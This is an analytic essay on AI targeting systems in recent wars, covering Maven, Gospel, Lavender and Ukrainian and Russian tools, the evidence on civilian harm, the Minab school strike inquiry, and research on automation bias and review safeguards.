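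An exercise could test whether reviewers accept wrong recommendations mainly because they lack time. The organisers would include some recommendations they know to be wrong, and give one group of reviewers three minutes per item and another group fifteen. If the second group catches many more mistakes, most of the problem is workload, and lectures on automation bias will do little about it. If both groups accept the same wrong targets, extra time isn't enough, and the staff need better training, better access to the evidence or a system that makes them look at the image before it shows them the label.

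## What does the record of deployed systems show?

A headquarters could run that exercise on its own reviewers but probably wouldn't publish the result. Outsiders have to judge these systems mainly by their use in wars, where conditions change from month to month and armed forces keep most of the data secret. The table gives the basic publicly available facts about five systems.

| System | What it takes in | What it recommends | Who approves |
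|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (US) | Satellite and drone images, radar, intercepts, documents | Possible targets, their priority, and what to strike them with | Commanders, through the normal chain of command |
| Gospel (Israel) | Surveillance data; the details are secret | Buildings and equipment to attack | An analyst, who decides whether to pass the target on |
| Lavender (Israel) | Intelligence on individuals | Men who may belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad | Intelligence officers, though how carefully is disputed |
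| Delta (Ukraine) | Drone video, satellite images, sensors, reports from troops | Mainly the type and position of enemy equipment | Unit commanders |
| Svod (Russia) | Satellite and drone intelligence, according to announcements | Options for commanders, according to announcements | Not public |

### Maven's first wars

The Pentagon sent Maven's detectors to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, eight months after it set up the project. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, cites figures from Manson's book that put the first models' accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. Somalia may have been easier for the models because developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led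 Maven's integration, told Manson that the war there was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower. She presumably means risks to the project, since a mistaken strike is just as dangerous to the people it hits.

An early case from Syria shows the limits of accuracy figures. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two farm workers driving home from an olive press and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a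 second review.

The detector did well by the usual measures. It found a real vehicle that people had missed, so a test that counted correctly detected vehicles would record this strike as a success. The fatal judgement was that the vehicle was a threat, and the public account doesn't say whether the software had any part in that.

### Twenty people and two thousand

According to CSET's 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. The corps developed the system with contractors through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSIS repeats the claim but quotes the same passage, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

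CSET's researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. They left out operational details because the system was in use, and they don't say what "performance" meant, which could have been the number of targets processed, the time each one took or the share that were correct. The two groups also faced different problems, since the 2003 cell worked against an enemy in a real war, while Scarlet Dragon ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The figure of 20 covers only the cell, but at least 21 companies helped to build the software, and an army that depends on it will need some of their engineers for as long as it runs.

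Even if the true requirement were 200 people, the saving would still be tenfold. Much of it may come from joining up computer systems rather than from AI recommendations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports a similar estimate of "six, eight, ten". A single database with a good approval form would remove a lot of that work without any AI.

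During the exercises, soldiers also noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and developers working alongside them improved it. New versions came out every 90 days, in time for the next exercise. Soldiers can only catch such faults if they look at the images themselves and have time to disagree with the software. Army leaders hope that units will eventually choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per target.

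### The campaign against Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 was Maven's first large public test. CSIS writes that the 1,000 or more targets struck on the first day were ten times what was possible before Maven. Officials say they used the system to identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). By the 32nd day, the government claimed 11,000 (Democracy Now!, *The AI War on Iran*). Together with Bateman and Manson's count for the first ten days, these figures give a rough picture of the pace.

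| Time since the start | Targets struck | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---:|---:|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 96 hours | More than 2,000 | 330 |
| 10 days | About 6,000 | 670 |
| 32nd day | 11,000 | 230 |

The counts may define a target in different ways, so the middle rows are unreliable. But the first day was clearly exceptional, as you would expect if the military had prepared most of those targets before the war. Former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) say it had. Fixed sites such as the Revolutionary Guard compound at Minab come from lists that people have compiled over decades, while AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets.

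Other accounts give the software a larger role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude, built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. These accounts can all be true. If the targets were already in a database, the software could have "suggested" them by selecting some, ranking them and matching them to weapons. Its main contribution would then have been to the plan, and the quality of the targets would have depended on older human work.

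Productivity claims need the same care. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the second Gulf War involved about a thousand targets and six months of planning by 50 to 100 people. In Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, this is a gain of 1,300 to 2,600 times, because 1,000 targets used to take 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks and now take one. In the same answer he said that the technology makes soldiers "50 times more productive than the adversary", a different comparison that no public data supports. His company sells the system, and the one planner must have relied on everyone who had researched the targets beforehand.

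None of these numbers measure whether the strikes achieved anything. A command bunker and an empty shed each add one to a count of 11,000, and the same total could come from a campaign with well-chosen targets or from one that kept striking targets because the software made it easy.

### Adoption ahead of published results

On 9 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg decided to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a formally approved program with its own line in the Pentagon's budget. His memo called for AI-enabled decisions to become "the cornerstone" of the military's command strategy. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget. It continued with these plans despite a dispute with Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use Claude.

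Less than a year earlier, in April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had criticised the wider command project that Maven is part of. It found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding the project and hadn't specified concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. Classified tests may have justified the decision on Maven, but nobody has published a detection error rate from the Iran campaign, or even a general statement of how well the system had to perform.

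From 1 October 2026, a new licence lets every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, use Maven on any network it can access. Before that, only certain commands could use it, and only on one secret network. About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August training summit. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users across the whole military, but that estimate starts from 20,000 in May 2025 and relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

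These figures are decent evidence that people find the software useful, but weak evidence about its recommendations, because many of the users use it for other tasks. For example, the Marines have replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, and officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Even these uses make it easier for a mistake in one unit's report to appear on another unit's map, and eventually in a list of options.

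### Did AI raise civilian deaths in Somalia?

Shabibi's November 2026 analysis is the most direct public attempt to relate Maven to civilian harm over a whole campaign. Britain-based Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived there with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny gives the results. The deaths per strike are calculated from those results.

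| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The title is accurate about the order of events, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise. It is less clear whether the data can separate Maven's effect from the effects of those other factors.

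At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

The higher toll could be chance. The two rates, one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) and one in five of 153 (about 31), differ by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±11 points. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single strike on a crowded house can change the average.

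The rules for strikes had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules would tend to raise both the number of strikes and the share that harm civilians, which is also the pattern in the table.

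The choice of periods makes this worse, because the "before" period starts in December 2015 and so contains about 15 months under the old rules and 9 under the new ones. A better test would divide the record into three periods: the old rules without Maven, the new rules without Maven, and the new rules with Maven. Comparing the last two would at least hold the formal rules constant. Airwars tracks individual strikes over time, so this comparison is possible, though the result might be inconclusive because nine months is short and the campaign was still gathering pace.

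Evidence from later years suggests that policy was the main reason for the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Somalia in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden, and at least 190 in under a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes therefore fell by about three quarters under Biden, even though Maven was spreading through the US military at the time. Similarly, Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations, which linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

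Maven could still have contributed. A government that wants more strikes needs more targets, and software that finds them makes the policy easier to carry out. If it did, the rules and the software reinforced each other, and there is no correct way to divide the deaths between them.

The death toll is also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command has since raised its total to six deaths, against an Airwars estimate of up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. The command accepts responsibility only when the evidence makes it more likely than not that its strike caused the harm, and it has sometimes reversed an earlier denial, as UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian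 deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* notes. Airwars includes alleged cases, so other forces may have caused some of the deaths it counts, but using the official count would leave almost nothing to compare.

The analysis therefore can't show that Maven increased civilian deaths. There is better support for Shabibi's more modest conclusion that no public evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate, despite its advocates' claims. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply as quoted in Bot Mutiny includes no figures.

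### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's air force ran out of targets in Gaza during the wars of 2014 and 2021, and the military set up a targets directorate in 2019 to find more. The directorate uses the Gospel, which looks for buildings and equipment that resemble known military sites. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that in the war of May 2021 "the machine" produced 100 targets a day, half of which the military attacked. Before that, the military had found 50 a year.

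According to other figures for the same 11-day war, about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck came from the Gospel. At Kohavi's rate, the number would have been about 550. He may have been describing the output of the whole directorate, which has hundreds of staff, rather than that of one program. In the war that began in October 2023, the directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets by early November, and the military said by mid-December that it had struck more than 22,000. NPR couldn't establish how many of these came from the Gospel.

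An after-action report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank sympathetic to the Israeli military, found that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't. Analysts had thrown away the intelligence they examined and rejected. A model trained on examples of a thousand weapons stores and no ordinary warehouses has little chance of learning to tell them apart. The rejected cases would also have been the best data for measuring false alarms.

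Lavender, an Israeli army system, lists people rather than buildings as potential targets. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines +972 and Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian, that it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants. The army approved it for wide use after checking a sample of its identifications and finding about 90 percent correct. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

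If the sample represented the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on it by mistake. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this figure isn't a count of wrongful deaths. Civilian harm could also exceed it, because the officers said that the army often bombed low-ranking suspects at home, where a strike on a correctly identified man could still kill his family. The 90 percent score also depends on how the checkers defined a militant. Counting police officers, or men who once lent a phone to a fighter, as militants would raise the score.

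Overwork, the usual explanation for the 20 seconds, is less likely than a decision by the officer's superiors that this step didn't need more time. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so he could have spent much longer on each one unless he had a great deal of other work. Another officer defended the practice, saying that it wasn't worth investing manpower in a junior militant and that one had to accept the system's margin of error.

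The army called some of the claims baseless. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and the "system" in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' account less than it first seems to, because a database can still rank people by how closely they resemble known militants, and the officers were describing actual practice, which can differ from the directives.

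Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's doubts about such short reviews would be consistent with the testimony if the 20 seconds covered only one officer's step, and others checked the house, the weapon and the expected civilian deaths. Six anonymous people can't establish how a whole army worked, but their testimony is worth taking seriously because they agreed on the system's central role and weren't all critics of it. The army could answer much of the question by publishing how long reviews took and how many names its analysts removed.

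Attention has stayed on these two programs, but Israel has others that filter data earlier. Internal documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe Server in the Sky, software on Hermes drones that detects and classifies possible targets and determines whether to send the information to headquarters. An analyst can reject a false alarm, but if the software wrongly discards the image of a child beside a launcher, nobody on the ground will know there was anything to check.

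### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine uses its systems every day against an enemy that jams signals, hides equipment and changes tactics. Delta almost certainly works well enough for troops to rely on it, but the claims about its performance come from the government. The defence ministry has said that Delta's detection software, Avengers, finds about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. That would be more than 600,000 a year, far more than Russia could have at the front, so the total must include many repeated sightings. The total also doesn't show how many detections a soldier watching the same video would have missed.

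GIS Arta, a separate Ukrainian tool, comes closer to recommending an action. It takes a target's coordinates and proposes which artillery, mortar or drone unit should attack it. Its developers have claimed that this cuts the delay before an attack from about 20 minutes to one. As with Maven, the gain may come more from replacing a chain of radio calls than from sophisticated software.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, is less enthusiastic than the ministry and told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He meant drones that home in on a target, not Delta, and he gave no test data. But his company makes such systems, so he has no obvious reason to play them down.

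There is much less evidence about Russia. The defence ministry has announced Svod, a system that is supposed to combine satellite images, drone video and other intelligence for commanders in the field, and to use AI to suggest courses of action. Reports in 2025 described trials and plans to issue it to front-line troops. The announcements are good evidence of what the ministry wants, but they don't establish how many units use Svod, whether its recommendations are sound, or whether commanders follow them.

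### What secrecy hides

Suppose that two armies each strike 700 targets, and that 70 of the strikes hit the wrong thing.

| | Army A | Army B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Targets the software recommends | 1,000 | 700 |
| Wrong recommendations | 270 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff reject | 200 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations that staff reject | 100 | 0 |
| Targets struck | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong targets struck | 70 | 70 |

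Suppose army A has bad software and careful reviewers who catch 74 percent of its mistakes, while army B has much better software and reviewers who approve everything. Army A needs a new detector, and army B needs to find out why its reviewers never reject a recommendation. Even a complete and accurate list of strikes would look the same for both, because they differ only in the recommendations their reviewers rejected. No army has published such a list of strikes for any of the systems above.

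Cases that become public are a poor sample. They tend to involve survivors who could talk to reporters, and somebody then has to reveal that AI was involved, which took more than six years at Barisha. Many cases never get that far. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, writes that the US military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025 alone. The sample also leaves out harm that AI helped prevent. If software spotted a family in a courtyard and an officer called off the strike, there would be no damage for reporters to investigate.

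Field evidence is better at showing that something happens than how often it happens. It establishes that these systems have helped plan thousands of strikes, that Maven's detection of a vehicle led to an attack whose survivor says he and his friends were farm workers, and that at least one officer reviewed targets in seconds. But to determine whether AI makes strikes more or less accurate, researchers would need to compare error rates with and without it, under the same rules and against similar targets.

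Sometimes the military itself may not know whether AI was used in a strike. In February 2024, an American air strike in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It was one of 85 strikes that night, and an official later said that Maven's algorithms had helped select the targets. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military accepted that the strike had probably killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence. The military said it couldn't tell whether AI had been used in that particular strike.

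## How did a school in Minab come to be struck?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Just Security, an American law website, puts the number of pupils there at 170 to 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes the strike as the deadliest reported in the war. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

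Anyone can check the public satellite images and lists of the dead, but almost everything about what happened inside the US military comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon hasn't published. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation of 19 September 2026, draws on more than two dozen current and former officials, who described a "cascade of preventable failures", according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Outright invention is unlikely with that many sources, but they aren't independent if most of them learned what they know from the same inquiry.

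The missiles were almost certainly American. The United States is the only party to the war that has Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

### The dead

Published death tolls range from 156 to about 180. The lowest comes from Minab's prosecutor, whose breakdown accounts for 155 of the 156: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Shalev also gives an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and a group of UN special rapporteurs used the same figure in a July letter to the US government, published by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2026). An essay excerpted in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school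 bombing* puts the toll at 175 to 180.

The number of children killed is less uncertain than the total death toll, since several later reports give 120 or 123. The Iranian foreign minister's early figure of at least 171 schoolgirls is therefore probably too high. Airwars recorded the victims' names and ages, which is the best way to settle such differences, but its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* says only that more than 100 schoolchildren died.

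Reports also disagree on whether two or three missiles hit the compound. Survivors told UN investigators that the school was struck twice, which makes a stray missile unlikely. The investigators concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact", according to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*. If they are right, the missiles hit where they were aimed, and the mistake was in choosing the target.

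### The building changed but its label didn't

By September 2016 a fence separated the school from the naval base, according to a New York Times analysis of commercially available satellite images, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed in *US Media Frames US Strike on School in Iran* (2026). Builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

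In 2019 US intelligence analysts noticed the changes. They logged remarks in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the database kept the old label. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports the same two failures, a missed note and systems that didn't exchange data.

Better data could have interrupted the events leading to the strike at this point with very little effort, because the military already had the information. But connecting the two systems might not have been enough. A remark such as "new wall, separate entrance" changes a site's category only if someone reads it and is responsible for checking whether the category is still right. The database must also be able to store the corrected category. If it treated the whole compound as one object, an analyst would have had to split it in two before either half could have a correct label.

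Such an error is unsurprising in a database of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of fixed sites change their use each year. Of 1,000 sites that nobody has checked for ten years, about 96 would have changed at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 percent). Auditors who checked 100 of these records at random would find nine or ten outdated entries on average, enough for a command to learn well before a war that its list wasn't safe to use as it was.

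The accounts of what the planners saw are not quite consistent. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, the walls had been up for about two years and the playground was visible in commercial images. The officials' images may have been blurred or older than reported, or nobody may have recognised the building as a school. A more careful look could have saved the school if the playground was visible in those images; otherwise, only a newer image or another source would have helped.

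### Was there time to check?

The Trump administration ordered the assault in the last days of February, and Bloomberg's sources said that the urgency cut the time for finalising targets. Staff also had more to review than usual. The Washington Post reported that hundreds of new locations had been added to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. It is unclear whether the school was one of them. If it was already on an older list, staff had had years to check it, and the rush removed only the last opportunity to do so.

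The shortage of time also explains less than it seems to. Checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take 10,000 minutes, and the 20 hypothetical reviewers in the earlier example have 14,400 minutes a day between them. If a specialist needed an hour to compare old and new images of each site, the same 20 people would need a little over four days, or less if they started with the sites whose latest images were oldest. Real staff had other work, and these times are guesses, but they suggest that staff could have rechecked the list if commanders had made it a priority.

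Three sources told CNN in July that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this directly contributed to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is true, an extra week might have made no difference, because officials who were willing to skip the check could have used the time to add more targets.

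### Who else could have caught it?

Imagery specialists can closely compare satellite photos to look for changes, but military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison at Minab. Without one, a reviewer who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Adding another officer to the approval chain would have helped little if that officer saw the same record.

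A reviewer with different sources would have had a much better chance of identifying the school. A fair amount of information about it was public, and civilian-protection teams are the most likely to look for such information because their job includes finding out who uses the buildings on and around a target. The administration had cut these teams before the war, and the remaining staff reportedly never reviewed the Minab site.

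The effect of the cuts is harder to establish than the cuts themselves. A full team might also have missed one school among more than 1,000 targets, especially if commanders didn't send it the whole list. But its mistakes would probably have been different from the database's, so a second check is worth having. For example, someone searching the internet for schools near each set of coordinates would not have needed access to the 2019 note.

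### Did Maven recommend the school?

The public evidence doesn't settle how the school came to be struck. Claude, working inside Maven, reportedly suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public source shows how far these overlapped with the targets the military struck. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

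Other officials played down the software's part, telling The New York Times (2026) in March that the error was unlikely to be the result of new technology and was probably a common kind of human error in war. The newspaper wrote that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. Cooper has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't show an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school.

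None of this rules out the claim by Bloomberg's sources that the military relied too heavily on AI. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained, and nobody seriously claims that Maven created it. But Maven could have selected the site from that database, ranked it highly, or shown it to a planner without a warning that the evidence was old. Even if a human picked the site, the lack of a warning could have mattered.

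Staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. A planner who expects this will take the absence of a flag as evidence that the record is current. That can lead to an error of omission even if the software never recommended anything.

The basis for the expectation isn't publicly clear. Maven may have had such a function and it failed, or staff may have assumed a function that didn't exist. The function could also have worked but checked the date of the record's last edit instead of its last observation.

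Palantir has said that it was not responsible for the underlying data. That is fair as far as correcting the label goes, since that was the job of the government agency that kept the database. But it doesn't answer whether Palantir's software showed users when anyone had last confirmed the label. A planner who saw "IRGC facility, last confirmed from an image of 2015" would have had an obvious reason to request a current image, which "IRGC facility" alone would not provide.

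Officials on both sides may also have interests to protect. People who bought or run Maven would prefer to blame an old database, while people who lost their jobs in civilian protection might prefer to blame the software and the cuts. The database failure is the best-supported explanation because both sides accept it. Overreliance on Maven is plausible but rests on anonymous accounts, and the claim that Maven recommended the school remains unproven.

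If the reports about Central Command and the bypassed warnings are right, procedure was more to blame than any one analyst's bias, because the command relied on software for a check without confirming that the software performed it.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials as saying that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that people may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that commanders mainly use the systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Such a system can perform well and still pass on a bad record. If it ranks sites by military value and ignores the age of the evidence, a school mislabelled as an IRGC facility will score as high as a real IRGC facility.

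### The report of a commander

The UN investigators' report says the US relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify this adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This complicates the explanation that the school was struck because of an old label.

If so, the planners had a recent report as well as an old one, and the recent one could have made the old one look current. The recent report may even have been accurate but about a different building. A message that a commander was "at the IRGC facility in Minab" could easily have referred to the naval complex next door, and if the database treated both as one site, nobody would have had a reason to ask which building was meant. The Karsk bridges raised the same problem of linking a name to the right object. More time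 would have helped here only if someone had used it to ask where the message came from.

This detail needs to be treated with caution because it isn't clear how the investigators learned of the intelligence. The US government didn't reply to their three letters, so they had no access to its records.

### Negligence or recklessness?

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck the school. The mission, a panel of three experts that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, said that the school was clearly identifiable and that it had no information that anyone used the school for military purposes. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd that day, but US Central Command denies carrying out that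 strike.

The UN report attributed the Minab strike to the US partly because only the US has Tomahawks, but also because of media reports about the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry. On that second point, the UN report and the newspapers share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as with the brigade at Karsk that had copied the patrol's message.

The mission's most contested claim is about what the Americans knew. According to the text quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School*, the mission considers that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", and that the US attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Broadly, people are negligent if they miss a risk they should have noticed, and reckless if they know about the risk and go ahead anyway.

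A planner who saw only the old label, and had no reason to doubt it, was at worst negligent. Evidence of recklessness would have to concern someone who knew more. The warnings that CNN's sources described would be such evidence, since they would show that senior officials knew many of their records were out of date. But the case for recklessness depends partly on whether it is enough to know that a list probably contains errors, without knowing that a particular building on it may be a school. The 2019 note would be strong evidence if anyone involved in the strike had read it, but every account suggests that nobody had.

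The mission also cited public statements by American leaders that, in its view, gave less priority to preventing civilian harm and complying with the law of war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for instance, had promised to do away with "stupid rules of engagement". Such statements indicate the leadership's priorities but don't explain why this building stayed on the target list.

The US government rejected the report without discussing how the school became a target, at least in the replies quoted in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A White House spokesperson said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the mission's accusation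 that the US was reckless, which doesn't depend on an intent to kill children.

Iran has since taken the dispute to court. Its vice president for legal affairs said in November that Iran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Some of the lawsuits were not yet registered.

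### Checks added to Maven

Maven has reportedly gained new checks since the strike, and The Decoder writes that AI is supposed to close the gaps that the inquiry found. Software could help by comparing a site's latest image with the one its label was based on, or by searching other databases for notes like the one from 2019. To use that note, it would need access to the system that held it, and would have to match the note to the right site and recognise that a new wall and entrance might mean a new use.

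A fair test would use sites whose history is already known, including some that changed from military to civilian use, and would count both missed changes and false alarms. If the software caught 90 percent of the 96 changed sites in the earlier example and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the other 904, staff would have about 267 flags to examine. At ten minutes each, this would take 45 hours, compared with 167 hours to check all 1,000 sites, and would uncover about 86 wrong labels. The other ten wrong labels would reach the planner without a flag, and a planner who knew that Maven now checks for old records would have more reason to believe them.

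## Which safeguards and rules govern machine recommendations?

A planner is less likely to rely on the absence of a warning if the screen also shows when somebody last confirmed each label. Adding this takes little work if the database keeps the date of the last observation, and so does marking a record as disputed, as with the Karsk bridge. Updating old entries is harder. If 200 of 1,000 entries rest on old images, somebody has to find satellite or drone time for new ones. A headquarters also has to choose sensible age limits, perhaps an hour for a launcher and a year for a building, because people soon ignore a warning that appears on nearly every entry.

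Showing users how confident a model is doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence in each prediction helped people judge when to trust it, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need information the model lacks. For a targeting officer, that could be a newer image.

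### Asking for the human's judgement first

To reduce anchoring, a system can ask reviewers for their own judgement before it shows the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways to make people deliberate. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals, with a simulated AI giving advice that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation at once. But people disliked the most effective designs most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy thinking hard. A tired officer might also get round the safeguard by entering "unclear" every time to see the machine's answer.

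Hiding the label isn't enough if reviewers see only images in which the software has found something, because they can guess what it found. The headquarters would have to mix in images without alerts. Reviewing these takes more time, but it also gives people a chance to spot launchers the software missed.

### When explanations backfire

Developers often propose explanations as a way to prevent blind trust, since a reviewer who sees the AI's reasons might notice a bad one. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did no better with explanations than with the AI's advice alone.

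*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

A link that opens the drone video at the right frame could help a targeting officer check a recommendation. A fluent paragraph about why a building is probably a command post is harder to check and may not give the software's real reason. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve readable records of a system's reasoning. Investigators could use these records after a strike, but showing them to a rushed reviewer might only make a bad recommendation more convincing.

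### Second reviews and planted errors

A second reviewer may be less useful than commanders expect. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. The crews were just as likely to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to report. To keep the reviews independent, the second reviewer should not see the first one's answer and should preferably use a different source. Since reviewing everything twice doubles the work, a headquarters might reserve second reviews for strikes in towns and for records past their age limit.

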